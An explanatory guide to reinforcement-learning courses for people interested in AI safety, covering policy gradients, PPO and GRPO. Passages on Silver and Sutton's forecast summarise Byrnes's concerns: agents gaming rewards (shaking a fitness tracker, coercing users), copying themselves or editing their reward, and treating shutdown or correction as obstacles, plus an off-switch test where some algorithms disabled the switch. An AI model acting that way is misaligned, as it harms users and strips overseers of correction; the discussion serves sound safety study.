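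A second example shows how much depends on β. Suppose the starting model nearly always gives a sensible answer with a score of 1, but once in a million times it writes gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores at 5. With β = 1, the best policy writes gibberish about once in 18,000 answers. With β = 0.25, it does so about 90% of the time. In real training, the model might never write the gibberish, and then RL can't reinforce it. But if the model does write it, a weak penalty won't stop RL from reinforcing it.

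Assuming success distorts the probabilities when an environment involves luck. For example, the recycling robot searching on a low battery has even odds of finding two cans or running flat, which gives a reward of −3. If we assume success with β = 1 and look only at the next reward, the calculated chance of a flat battery is 0.7% instead of 50%, because assuming success implies good luck as well as good actions. We can avoid this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change. A model that writes a single answer doesn't have this problem, because adding a word to a text involves no luck.

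### The case for a return to classical RL

The courses mostly cover value functions, exploration and planning, which RLHF uses much less. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this is temporary. They say that RLHF avoided the need for value functions by relying on human judgments, that knowledge from human text reduced the need to explore, and that reasoning in human terms reduced the need for a model of the environment, or *world model*. Their claim about value functions is a little too strong, since PPO normally trains a critic (a learned value function), though GRPO does not.

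Silver and Sutton think that imitating people will not take AI far beyond what people know. They expect the next agents to learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results such as exam scores or a user's heart rate. Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematics, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated another hundred million by trial and error. They also count DeepSeek's R1 as an early sign of the change. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about $1 billion.

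Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret. As a safeguard, they propose a reward that can change. For example, when a user asks to get fitter, a neural network turns heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, so people can correct a bad reward before it does much harm. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

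Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on this kind of agent, agrees with much of the forecast but thinks the safeguard would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that an agent could raise a step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. A capable enough agent could also force the user to exercise or to report being satisfied. Adjusting the mix of signals doesn't help if every mix rewards something dangerous.

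Byrnes's second objection is that the critic's estimate of a plan can differ from the real reward when the plan is unlike any the agent has tried. The agent relies on this estimate because it has to judge a plan before carrying it out. People do something similar when they refuse an addictive drug that would trigger reward in their brain. Training normally corrects the critic afterward, but that is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or to edit its reward.

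Developers deal with such problems today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents are good enough at planning to treat corrections as an obstacle. Langlois and Everitt's off-switch test gives this some support, although the environment was tiny and only some of the algorithms disabled the switch. Byrnes mostly argues from examples of how a reward could go wrong, which doesn't prove that no good reward exists. Byrnes thinks one probably does, but that nobody has found it.

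A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that companies may have to solve reward hacking just to make their agents useful, and the solution might then help with alignment too. Byrnes replied that trial and error can fix the visible cases, and that the real concern is future systems where RL plays a much larger role.

Byrnes is less worried about language models, because they get most of their behavior from imitating people. The penalty in RLHF helps preserve that behavior, while an agent that learns mainly from experience might have no human reference to stay close to. In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that developers write RL reward functions in code rather than ordinary language, which makes it harder to say what they mean. The contrast with language models has weakened since April 2025, because developers now use much more RL to train them.

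### Choosing a course

Readers who find Silver and Sutton convincing have good reason to study the classical material closely, including Silver's lectures on planning and exploration. For them, CS234 is a better follow-up than CS224R because its 2026 schedule has three sessions on exploration, while CS224R had one in 2025 and none in 2026.

Byrnes's view leads to nearly the same reading list, with more attention to critics and world models, but the aim is different. Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of researchers working on the safety of very advanced AI focus on language models. A newcomer to the other problem could therefore make more of a difference, but would have few people to learn from, and Byrnes calls the work "a bit of a lonely pursuit". None of these courses teaches that problem directly. One way to start is to write out a reward function and look for ways to cheat it, as Byrnes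 asks Silver and Sutton to do. For the hammering task, a newcomer could work out how the program checks that the nail is in, and how else the robot could pass that check.

The larger group who want to work on language models can start with lectures 1, 2, 4 and 7 of Silver's course, which take about six hours. The two language-model lectures from CS224R in 2025 are a good next step, followed by that course's default project. This route is compatible with both forecasts, since lectures 4 and 7 also cover the critics and policy gradients a learner would need for experience-based agents.

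## OpenAI's Spinning Up in Deep RL

Joshua Achiam was the main developer of Spinning Up, which OpenAI released on November 8, 2018. Achiam was then a research scientist on OpenAI's safety team and a PhD student at Berkeley, according to the course's author page. The university courses were for machine learning students in general, but Achiam had newcomers to AI safety in mind from the start. Spinning Up's *Introduction* tells people who want to help with safety but don't know how: "here is what you should study!"

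OpenAI saw a gap between reading about deep RL and being able to do it. No standard textbook on deep RL existed in 2018, many papers left out important details, and the big code libraries were hard to learn from. In the launch post, OpenAI also cited its Scholars and Fellows programs as a reason for the project, because they had shown that people with little or no machine learning experience could quickly become practitioners with the right guidance.

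### The bet on deep RL

OpenAI was right to predict that deep learning would be central to powerful AI. Its similar prediction about deep RL looked doubtful for a few years, until RLHF and then reasoning models made it look much better. OpenAI didn't foresee in the course that RL would start from a large language model that already knows a lot. Spinning Up's readers train small networks from scratch, so they learn the right family of algorithms but on very different problems.

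OpenAI also told readers that they could make a difference on AI safety by becoming experts on this material. That claim is harder to defend, and Achiam later gave a reason to doubt it. The epilogue of Achiam's PhD thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), discusses constrained RL, in which an agent maximizes reward while keeping some separately measured cost below a limit. Achiam wrote that even the best constrained RL algorithm in the world would not make a question-answering AI reliable on medical questions unless someone had first collected correct medical data and worked out how to evaluate the answers. Achiam also thought that most AI safety researchers knew too little about how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers manage risk, for example by listing hazards early and reviewing them at each stage of a project. Spinning Up doesn't teach these risk management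 methods, or how to collect such data and evaluate answers.

### What the course contains

The introduction has three parts. The first covers the vocabulary, the second covers the main kinds of algorithms, and the third derives the policy gradient. The rest of the course consists of an essay, a reading list, exercises and a code library.

The main advice in Achiam's (2018) essay *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* is to write the core algorithms from scratch, simplest first. Achiam suggests starting with the basic policy gradient, then DQN (the Atari program), then A2C (an actor–critic method), PPO and DDPG. Simple versions take about 250 to 300 lines each, and a bare policy gradient takes about 80. Achiam advises testing on tasks so easy that a run takes less than five minutes, because broken RL code usually runs without an error message but fails to learn. If an agent doesn't learn, Achiam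 recommends assuming there is a bug before adjusting any settings.

The second half of the essay is about research, and much of its advice applies equally well to language models. Researchers comparing a new method with an old one should spend as much time tuning the old one as the new one. They should run fresh experiments for the final results and commit in advance to reporting whatever comes out. If a method combines several changes, they should remove them one at a time to find out which ones help.

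Achiam expects considerable background from readers, who should know probability, multivariable calculus and the standard neural network architectures, and be able to write a simple supervised learning program.

OpenAI's *Key Papers in Deep RL* lists 105 papers, of which six are in the safety section. Four of the six are about safe exploration, which means avoiding damage while the agent is still learning by trial and error. The other two have aged better:

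- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) sets out a list of research problems, including reward hacking.
- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) fits a reward model to people's comparisons, the method that RLHF later applied to language models.

The newest paper on the list is from 2019, and none of the papers covers training a language model with RL. A reader who wants to work on reward hacking in current models could read these two and skip the other four.

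OpenAI's five *Exercises* come with solutions, which makes them easier to do alone than Sutton and Barto's. In the first, the reader writes a function that calculates the log-probability of continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. In the second, the reader builds the policy network for PPO, and the supplied code trains it to balance a pendulum. To pass, the policy has to average more than 500 points out of 1,000 in the last five rounds of training, or reach the maximum. The code checks both exercises automatically. The third is much harder, because the reader has to fill in the main equations of the TD3 algorithm.

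The last two exercises are about failure. In one, the reader trains a simulated hopping robot with a critic that gets 80 training steps per round, and with one that gets none. According to OpenAI, few things affect a policy-gradient method more drastically than the quality of the critic. In the other exercise, the reader runs a program with and without a hidden bug, compares the results, and has to find the bug without looking at the correct code. Both exercises use three seeds for each version because results can vary a lot between seeds.

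In all of these tasks the environment supplies the reward, so the reader never has to write a reward function or ask whether it measures the right thing. This is a large omission for a course aimed at people interested in safety.

### Six algorithms with the tricks removed

The code library has six algorithms:

| Algorithm | Data | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla policy gradient (VPG) | On-policy | Make actions more likely in proportion to their advantage |
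| Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) | On-policy | Restrict how far each update can move the policy |
| PPO | On-policy | Get a similar restriction from a simpler calculation |
| Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) | Off-policy | Learn action values, and train a policy to pick the action with the highest value |
| Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) | Off-policy | Make DDPG more stable, partly by using the lower of two value estimates |
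| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | Off-policy | Add a bonus for acting randomly |

Achiam (2020) explains in *Spinning Up Documentation* that the six algorithms were chosen to follow two lines of development, one leading to PPO and the other to SAC. PPO and SAC were close to the best available at the time for reliability and efficient use of data. All six use small networks that can't process images, so a learner can't use them to play Atari from the screen.

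Spinning Up doesn't include DQN, even though Achiam's essay recommends it as the second algorithm to write. A reader who follows that advice has no Spinning Up version to compare with their own. Users asked for DQN when OpenAI reviewed the course in April 2019, but OpenAI never added it. Someone planning to work on language models will hardly miss it, because policy gradients dominate there. The omission is a bigger problem for someone who wants to follow up the research on Q-learning and off switches, because those results depend on which algorithm the agent uses.

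Achiam kept the code as simple as possible. The algorithms share almost no code, so a reader can understand one file without searching through others, and the files follow the same layout, so the second is easier to read than the first. Achiam also left out many of the small tricks that researchers use to improve results. For example, none of the algorithms use observation normalization, which rescales the agent's inputs to similar ranges. Without it, a joint angle that varies between −1 and 1 might have much less influence on the network than a speed that varies between −50 and 50. The SAC implementation also omits some terms from the original code that keep the network's outputs from becoming extreme.

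The simpler code performs worse on some tasks. OpenAI describes the algorithms as "reasonably good" and warns readers to be careful about using them for scientific comparisons. A new method may beat Spinning Up's PPO because this PPO lacks a trick that other versions have. Learners who understand every line of it may also still be confused by the versions that researchers use, which have many more details. I think Achiam made the right choice for a first reading, because it is easier to add a trick to an algorithm one understands than to work out which of 20 details are essential.

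### Deriving the policy gradient

Part 3 of *Spinning Up*, which derives the policy gradient, is the most useful chapter for people interested in language models because PPO and GRPO both build on that result. The derivation takes about a page and requires only basic calculus.

Let θ (theta) stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Let τ (tau) be a trajectory and R(τ) its undiscounted return. The expected return adds up the return of every possible trajectory, weighted by its probability:

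J(θ) = Σ P(τ|θ) R(τ)

We want the gradient ∇J, which tells us how J changes when we change each parameter slightly. Changing the policy doesn't change the return of any given trajectory, only how likely that trajectory is:

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ|θ) R(τ)

This is correct but useless in practice. There are far too many trajectories to list, and the sum is no longer a weighted average, so we can't estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. The *log-derivative trick* solves this problem. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇log P equals ∇P divided by P, and therefore ∇P = P × ∇log P. If we substitute that into the sum, the probability comes back as a weight:

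∇J = Σ P(τ|θ) ∇log P(τ|θ) R(τ) = E[∇log P(τ|θ) R(τ)]

The probability of a trajectory is a product, and taking the log turns it into a sum of separate terms for the starting state, the environment and the policy. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the gradient of all the others is zero:

∇J = E[Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × R(τ)]

The sum now runs over the steps of one episode. To estimate the gradient, we run the policy for a number of episodes, calculate the quantity in brackets for each and take the average. We don't need to know how the environment works. We also don't need to differentiate the reward, so it can come from a person's rating or a pass-or-fail unit test. This is why the same method works for robots, RLHF and RLVR.

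Two changes make the estimate less noisy. The formula weights every action by the return of the whole episode, including rewards that arrived before the action. If an episode has three steps with rewards of 5, 0 and 1, all three actions get a weight of 6, although the second and third had nothing to do with the 5. The first change, *reward-to-go*, counts only the rewards from each action onward, so the weights become 6, 1 and 1. Earlier rewards add noise in a small batch, but their contributions cancel out over many episodes, so dropping them leaves the average gradient the same.

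Reward-to-go makes no difference for a language model that gets one reward at the end of its answer. With rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the weights are 1, 1 and 1 with or without it.

The second change does help language models. We can subtract a *baseline* from the weight, as long as it depends only on the state and not on the action. The usual choice is the value function:

∇J = E[Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × (reward-to-go − V(sₜ))]

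This leaves the average unchanged because the action probabilities must add to 1. If one action becomes more likely, the others become less likely by the same total amount, so weighting every action by the same number has no effect on average. The quantity in the last brackets is an estimate of the advantage. In practice nobody knows the true value function, so most programs train a critic to predict the reward-to-go.

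### One update by hand

Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B. It stores a number for each, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(A) = exp(x_A) / (exp(x_A) + exp(x_B))

Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The policy picks A and gets a reward of 1. The gradient of log π(A) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, A's logit rises to 0.05 and B's falls to −0.05. The new probability of A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.525.

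Now suppose that B would have earned 0. If the policy had picked B, the update would have multiplied the gradient by 0 and changed nothing. With a baseline of 0.5, the average reward, the result is different:

| Action picked | Reward | New probability of A, no baseline | New probability of A, baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 52.5% | 51.2% |
| B | 0 | 50% | 51.2% |

The average change in the logits is the same in both columns. But with the baseline, the change is the same whichever action the policy picks, so in this example the noise disappears.

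The effect is much bigger if we add 100 to both rewards. A is still better by 1 point, but without a baseline, a single update would raise the probability of whichever action the policy picked first to more than 99.99%, even if it was the worse one. With a baseline of 100.5, the update is exactly the same as before. GRPO uses this kind of baseline when it compares each reward with an average, which is why it doesn't need a critic.

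OpenAI shows the simplest version in a 128-line program, which a reader can switch to reward-to-go by adding one short function and changing two lines. The program calculates a "loss" by multiplying the log-probability of each action by its weight, averaging the results, and reversing the sign. OpenAI warns that the "loss function means nothing," although people who have trained other neural networks expect a falling loss to mean that training is going well.

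With the two-action policy, for example, if an action has a negative advantage and we keep updating on that one sample, its probability falls toward zero and the loss falls toward minus infinity. The loss looks better, but the advantage estimate may have been wrong, and the policy has stopped trying an action that might be good. The formula is valid only for data from the current policy, so strictly we should collect new data after every step. PPO reuses each batch for several steps, which is partly why it needs to limit policy changes. Average return is the number to watch, although for a language model even that measures only how well the model satisfies the reward model or the checker.

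### What learners reported

Jun Shern Chan worked through the recommended curriculum in 2020 while holding a full-time job, spending about 15 hours a week for six months, or roughly 360 hours. The first three months went to learning prerequisites Chan lacked, and the last three to writing the main algorithms. Chan was pleased at the end but still felt like a beginner.

Chan got the idea from a podcast interview with Daniel Ziegler, who had spent six weeks full time reading and reimplementing deep RL papers and then got a job at OpenAI. Ziegler had probably finished those six weeks before Spinning Up came out, because OpenAI's launch post thanks a "Daniel Zeigler", presumably a misspelling, among the people who contributed to the release. His later work on early RLHF for language models suggests that skills from classical deep RL can carry over, but his story, which people sometimes mention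 together with Spinning Up, isn't evidence that the course teaches those skills.

The two cases are still useful for planning. Six 40-hour weeks come to 240 hours. Chan spent about 360 hours in total, but only about 180 of them on the algorithms. For someone who doesn't already know the mathematics and programming, learning them may take as long as learning deep RL.

In *Spinning Up in Deep RL: Getting Started*, Jack Koch began a study diary in November 2020 with a one-month plan. Koch wanted a career reducing existential risks from AI and had noticed that RL often came up in discussions of the subject. Koch spent about the first two days reading the introduction and getting the software to work. PPO ran without trouble on a simulated moon lander, but watching a video of the result from a remote computer required setting up a remote desktop. The robot tasks needed the physics simulator MuJoCo,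 which then required a license, and Spinning Up didn't support the simulator's latest version.

*My experience with OpenAI Spinning Up* (2020) is a four-day diary by another learner who had similar trouble a month later, and who was waiting for MuJoCo for part of that time. The learner understood the basic policy gradient but found the other algorithms very technical, and the TD3 exercise difficult without the mathematics behind it. That fits with Chan's three months of preparation.

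In February 2019, OpenAI held a one-day Spinning Up workshop for about 90 people, chosen from more than 500 applicants. Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, spoke about how easy it is to give agents the wrong incentives, and Ziegler showed participants how to write a DQN step by step. Participants praised the individual help, but many either didn't know what project to attempt or ran out of time. OpenAI concluded afterwards that learners need a curriculum, mentors and projects at the right level, and that only the curriculum is easy to provide to large numbers of people. Spinning Up provides the curriculum, but people who study it alone have to find mentors and suitable projects themselves.

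Alex Turner, the safety researcher who reviewed Sutton and Barto's textbook in 2018, gave the course its strongest endorsement in 2020, calling it the most useful material for RL beginners outside a class. The praise was somewhat faint, because Turner also found it "kinda sad" that a short web tutorial could beat the textbooks, and said most of their own knowledge came from research, classes and conversations with other graduate students.

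We shouldn't conclude too much from these accounts. People who give up after a week rarely write about it, so the published stories probably make the course look more effective than it is. The two diaries cover only the first few days. Nobody compared similar learners who used different resources, so we can't tell whether Chan would have done better with Levine's Berkeley course, for example. All of these reports also date from before ChatGPT, when a safety researcher could expect to work on the kind of agents that Spinning Up covers. We can't learn from them how well the course prepares someone for research on language models.

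### Does it still run?

OpenAI fixed problems quickly for the first three weeks after the release, then reviewed the course in April 2019. The most important request was for an alternative to TensorFlow 1, the neural network library that the original code used. OpenAI released a PyTorch version in January 2020, covering every algorithm except TRPO. Since then OpenAI has kept the course in maintenance mode, promising to repair serious bugs but planning no major updates. By the spring of 2021, more than 5,500 GitHub users had starred the code, according to Achiam.

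In 2026 the original code is hard to install on a new computer. OpenAI's *Installation* page still tells readers to use Python 3.6, which no longer gets security updates, and to obtain a MuJoCo license, although MuJoCo has been free since 2021. The code also depends on Gym, OpenAI's old library of practice environments, which has been succeeded by Gymnasium. The Farama Foundation's *gymnasium 1.3.0* (2026), released in April, requires Python 3.10 or later, so a reader who follows the official instructions can't use the current environments. The old Python interface to MuJoCo is also out of date, and the Farama Foundation's *Installation* page for its robotics library lists the environments that need it as "legacy".

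Volunteers have made the code easier to run. One learner got the old version working in a Docker container, which packages the code with the old software it needs. The GitHub user soohoonc has published a copy updated for Python 3.12, and monigarr has published one that works with Gymnasium and newer versions of MuJoCo. Either copy is a better place to start than the original, but a learner should first check that the agent reaches roughly the scores on OpenAI's benchmark page, since a small mistake in an update could make the agent learn less well without causing an error.

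None of this affects the written material, which anyone can read in a browser. For someone interested in language models, the best use of a weekend is probably to read the three-part introduction and Achiam's essay, work through the derivation on paper, and then get the 128-line program running with Gymnasium. The program needs a few small edits, because Gymnasium returns an extra item when an episode starts and five items instead of four after each action. A learner could then write a separate short program for the two-action problem above, with both logits starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1. After picking A, a single step of plain gradient ascent should raise A's probability to about 0.525.

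## Hugging Face's Deep Reinforcement Learning Course

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, arranged its free RL course in roughly the opposite order to Spinning Up. Achiam wanted learners to write the algorithms themselves, simplest first. Hugging Face's learners use a library to train an agent with PPO in the first unit, and don't write PPO themselves until the last. Thomas Simonini led the course, which launched in May 2022 according to KDnuggets' *HuggingFace Has Launched a Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Course* (2022). Version 2.0, a rewrite released that December, moved policy gradients ahead of the unit on the Unity game engine and added the libraries CleanRL and Sample Factory.

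### The units

Each of the eight main units combines written theory with a programming exercise.

| Unit | Subject | Task | Who writes the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to deep RL | Land a spacecraft | Stable-Baselines3 |
| Bonus 1 | A first Unity agent | Teach Huggy the dog to fetch a stick | Unity ML-Agents |
| 2 | Q-learning | Frozen Lake and Taxi, two small grid games | The learner |
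| 3 | Deep Q-learning | Play Space Invaders | RL Baselines3 Zoo |
| Bonus 2 | Automatic tuning of settings | Use the Optuna tool | Not applicable |
| 4 | Policy gradients | Balance a pole and fly a helicopter | The learner |
| 5 | Unity | Hit targets with snowballs and explore pyramids | Unity ML-Agents |
| 6 | Actor–critic methods | Control simulated robots | Stable-Baselines3 |
| 7 | Several agents at once | Play soccer | Unity ML-Agents |
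| 8, part 1 | PPO | Land the spacecraft again | The learner, following CleanRL |
| 8, part 2 | PPO on a harder game | Play Doom | Sample Factory |
| Bonus 3 | Further research topics | Reading | Not applicable |

Learners publish their trained agents on the Hub, Hugging Face's site for sharing models. According to Hugging Face's *The certification process*, passing 80% of the assignments earns a certificate of completion, passing all of them earns a certificate of excellence, and there is no deadline. Most assignments require a minimum score. The score is the agent's average reward minus the standard deviation across episodes, so an erratic agent needs a higher average to pass.

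### Landing a spacecraft in an afternoon

Hugging Face's *Train your first Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, the exercise for unit 1, uses Google Colab, a service that runs Python in a browser. Learners therefore avoid most of the installation trouble that the Spinning Up diarists had.

The agent observes eight numbers, including the lander's position, speed and angle, and whether each leg is touching the ground. It can fire one of three engines or do nothing. It gains reward for approaching the landing pad and slowing down, and loses some for tilting. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3. A safe landing adds 100 and a crash subtracts 100.

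After importing the libraries, the learner needs only three lines to create the environment and train the agent:

```python
env = make_vec_env("LunarLander-v2", n_envs=16)
model = PPO("MlpPolicy", env)
model.learn(total_timesteps=1_000_000)
```

The first line starts 16 copies of the game, the second sets up PPO with a small neural network, and the third trains the network for a million steps, which takes about 20 minutes. The learner then tests the agent for ten episodes in a fresh copy of the game. A final command, `package_to_hub`, tests the agent again, records a video, writes a description called a *model card* and uploads everything.

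Simonini's own agent, which the exercise presents as ready to land on the moon, averaged 200.20 with a standard deviation of 20.80. The certificate's score is the mean minus the standard deviation, so this agent gets 179.4, below the pass mark of 200. A learner who gets the same result has to train for longer or change the settings, and then it matters what the three lines left out.

### What the learner didn't decide

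The suggested solution adds six settings "to accelerate the training", and Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* fills in the rest. These are the main ones:

| Decision | Library default | Course's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two layers of 64 units | Same |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | Same |
| How far PPO can profit from changing an action's probability | 20% either way | Same |
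| Rescale advantages in each small batch | Yes | Same |
| Limit on the size of each gradient | 0.5 | Same |
| Seed | None | Same |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Decay λ in the advantage estimate | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Bonus for acting randomly | 0 | 0.01 |
| Steps per game copy before an update | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 4 |

The small change in discount factor from 0.99, the library's default, to 0.999 makes a distant landing count for much more. If the lander is 300 steps from a safe landing, the 100-point bonus is worth about 5 points now at γ = 0.99 and about 74 at γ = 0.999. With the default, the agent therefore has much less incentive to land until it is close to the ground. The exercise doesn't explain this, so a learner who types the short version and gets a lander that hovers might blame PPO, the number of steps or bad luck.

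The number of game copies also determines how often the policy changes. With 16 copies and 1,024 steps each, PPO collects 16,384 steps before it updates, so a million steps allow only about 61 rounds of data collection. One copy would allow about 977 rounds, each using much less varied data.

Because no seed is set, running the same code twice gives different agents. The test also averages only ten episodes. With a standard deviation of 20.8, that average has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so an agent near the pass mark could pass one test and fail the next.

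Stable-Baselines3 does log useful clues, such as how often the policy hit PPO's limit and how much of the variation in returns the critic can predict. If the critic predicts almost none of it, the advantages are probably very noisy. Unit 1 doesn't teach learners to interpret these numbers. The library's *Reinforcement Learning Resources* says that users are assumed to know the basics of RL already, and lists this course among the places to learn them.

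### Writing the algorithms

Learners implement Q-learning in unit 2, REINFORCE in unit 4 and PPO in the first part of unit 8. In the deep Q-learning exercise, *Deep Q-Learning with Atari Games using RL Baselines3 Zoo*, they instead edit a settings file and run a few commands. Hugging Face recommends CleanRL's version to anyone who wants to write the algorithm. Training for ten million steps takes about nine hours, so Simonini suggests one million, which takes about 90 minutes.

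Unit 4 is the most useful for people interested in language models. Hugging Face's *Hands on* gives learners a partly written REINFORCE program, in which they define a network, collect episodes and calculate the reward-to-go. The solutions are on the same page. The program also contains a deliberate bug that makes it always pick the most likely action instead of sampling one.

This bug is easy to notice because the program stops with a variable type error. If the code picked the most likely action and stored it in the expected format, the program would run normally but the agent would stop exploring. That bug would be much harder to find, and closer to the silent bugs that Achiam warned about.

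Learners could easily miss one decision in this short program. After each episode, it takes the reward-to-go at each step, subtracts the episode's average and divides by the standard deviation. According to a comment in the code, this makes training more stable. Balancing the pole earns 1 point per step, and the exercise doesn't discount, so the reward-to-go in a 20-step episode falls from 20 to 1. After rescaling, it falls from roughly +1.6 to −1.6. In a perfect episode of 500 steps, the rescaled values run from about +1.7 to −1.7.

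The update therefore makes the last actions of a perfect episode less likely. The average also depends on the agent's actions, since they determine how long the pole stays up, and this breaks the rule for baselines in Spinning Up's derivation. This probably does little harm here, because the actions just before a fall usually caused it. But with no discount and a single reward at the end, as is common for language models, subtracting the episode's average would leave zero for every step, and the agent would learn nothing. GRPO avoids this by averaging over several answers.

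### Does it help to start with a library?

The library gives beginners a working agent on the first day. Its code is well tested, so a failed run is more likely to come from the settings or the environment than from a bug in the algorithm, whereas someone who starts by writing PPO also has to check their own code for bugs.

The drawback is that a successful run gives a learner little practice in diagnosing failures. Hugging Face seems to agree that libraries aren't enough, because *Hands-on*, its PPO exercise in unit 8, says that writing an algorithm from scratch is the best way to understand it.

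Learners' accounts give limited evidence on this question. The blogger castorfou started in May 2022 and trained the lander without reporting any trouble. Later, castorfou's own REINFORCE agent balanced the pole perfectly, scoring 500 in every test episode, but its results on the helicopter game varied a lot. Simonini recommended tuning the settings, which may well have worked, but an automatic search can find better settings without showing why the old ones failed.

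*Hugging Face Deep RL Course* is Yu's enthusiastic account of the course, written after finishing version 2.0. Yu describes implementing a deep Q-network in unit 3, but the exercise supplies the algorithm, and in the same passage Yu mentions training the agent with Stable-Baselines3. This may just be loose wording, but it shows how easily using an algorithm can feel like writing one.

Another learner published both landers side by side in *Deep RL Course*. The library's PPO averaged about 230, while the learner's own PPO averaged about 156 after 4 million steps, four times as many as unit 1 recommends. The gap could come from a bug, the settings or the seed, and a single run of each version isn't enough to determine which. But the learner at least has a specific problem to investigate, which someone who stopped at unit 1 would not have.

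None of these people reports being stuck on a failed run in one of the library units, so the worry about learning with libraries first is plausible but unproven. I think the order is fine as long as learners go back to unit 1 afterward. They could train the lander with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, using three seeds for each, and predict the difference before looking at the results. At 20 minutes per run, the six runs take about two hours.

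### The course in 2026

*The Hugging Face Deep Reinforcement Learning Class* (Simonini and Sanseviero, 2023), the course's code repository, now describes the course as in a "low-maintenance state". The leaderboard no longer works, and neither does AI vs. AI, which matched learners' soccer teams against each other in unit 7. Learners can still train a soccer team and watch it play.

The exercises still send learners to the leaderboard to find out whether they passed, so learners have to subtract the standard deviation from the average themselves. The repository's notice also somewhat overstates the course's condition by saying that all the other exercises remain fully accessible. Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/deep-rl-class issues and pull requests* lists about 30 reports labeled as bugs in the exercises from roughly the year to late 2024. Unit 4 and the first part of unit 8 still use the outdated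 Gym library. *REINFORCE Agent playing Pixelcopter-PLE-v0* describes how one learner got around this by adapting the unit 4 program.

The certificate has become unreliable too. In *Error Generating Deep RL Course Certificate*, a Hugging Face forum thread last active on June 30, 2026, a learner couldn't get one despite passing about 82% of the assignments. A volunteer tested a copy of the program that issues certificates and found that it failed when adding the learner to the official list of graduates, a problem only Hugging Face's staff could fix.

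The volunteer's description also shows how easy the certificate would be to cheat. The program reads each score from the model card in the learner's own repository, so a learner could edit the number, which would be reward tampering. Uploading a copy of someone else's agent would be closer to specification gaming, since the score would be real but wouldn't measure the learner's skill.

People were apparently still taking the course in the fall of 2026. Zheng's *REINFORCE playing Pixelcopter* used the seed 20260912, which looks like a date in September. The helicopter agent averaged 35.4 with a standard deviation of 26.2, for a score of 9.2 against a pass mark of 5. Zheng disclosed that AI had helped write and run the code, and warned that ten episodes were a small sample. AI can now fill in the gaps in these exercises within seconds, so learners who want to understand the algorithms have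 to choose to write the code themselves.

### Hugging Face's teaching on language models

None of the eight main units covers RL on language models. After finishing the course, Yu listed building an RLHF system among the things to try next. Hugging Face now also offers an LLM Course and an Agents Course, which covers building and deploying agents.

The LLM Course is the better choice for RL. Its chapter on reasoning models, added in 2025, teaches GRPO with TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models after pretraining. TRL is about as convenient as Stable-Baselines3. The learner names a model, a dataset and a reward function, and starts training.

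TRL hides many of the same kinds of decisions, including the learning rate, the limit on policy changes and the way it rescales rewards. It also hides some that don't arise when training a lunar lander. By late 2025, it sampled eight answers to each prompt by default. If all eight fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The defaults also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which saves the memory needed to hold a second copy of the model. A learner who had read about RLHF might reasonably assume the penalty was included.

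The big difference is that learners have to supply the reward, which the environment's designers had already chosen in the lunar lander exercise. In the LLM Course's practice exercise, the reward depends only on how close an answer's length is to 50 characters, so 50 characters of nonsense would earn the maximum. The exercise is meant to show how the software works, but it is also a good first experiment for someone interested in reward hacking. A learner could read a sample of answers before and after training, turn on the penalty, and check whether answers of the right length still make sense.

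## Writing PPO from scratch with CleanRL

In the last unit of Hugging Face's course, learners write PPO by following CleanRL, a code library meant to be read as well as run. Its main rule is that a single file holds everything about an algorithm, including the parts that only one kind of task needs (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, *CleanRL*, 2021).

### One file per algorithm

CleanRL has three main PPO files. The one for simple tasks such as CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) has 321 lines, the one for Atari games has 337, and the one for simulated robots has 331. Most of the code is the same in all three. A software engineer would normally move the shared code into a separate module, because otherwise anyone who finds a bug has to fix it three times. Huang and colleagues accept that duplication because a reader can put two files side by side and see every difference. Going from CartPole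 to Atari changes about 30 lines.

Modular libraries such as Stable-Baselines3 are easier to use but harder to read. To understand one algorithm, a researcher typically has to follow 7 to 15 files, which can contain thousands of lines. Changes also take more work. Invalid action masking, which prevents an agent from choosing moves that a game doesn't allow, takes about 40 lines in CleanRL but can take more than 600 in a modular library.

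Spinning Up's code is also easy to read, but Achiam kept it simple by omitting many of the tricks that researchers use. CleanRL includes them, which makes its files harder for a beginner, but its PPO matches Stable-Baselines3's on the Atari game Breakout. It also includes DQN, which Spinning Up lacks. Other programmers have adopted the single-file approach, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists similar collections for offline RL and for the JAX library.

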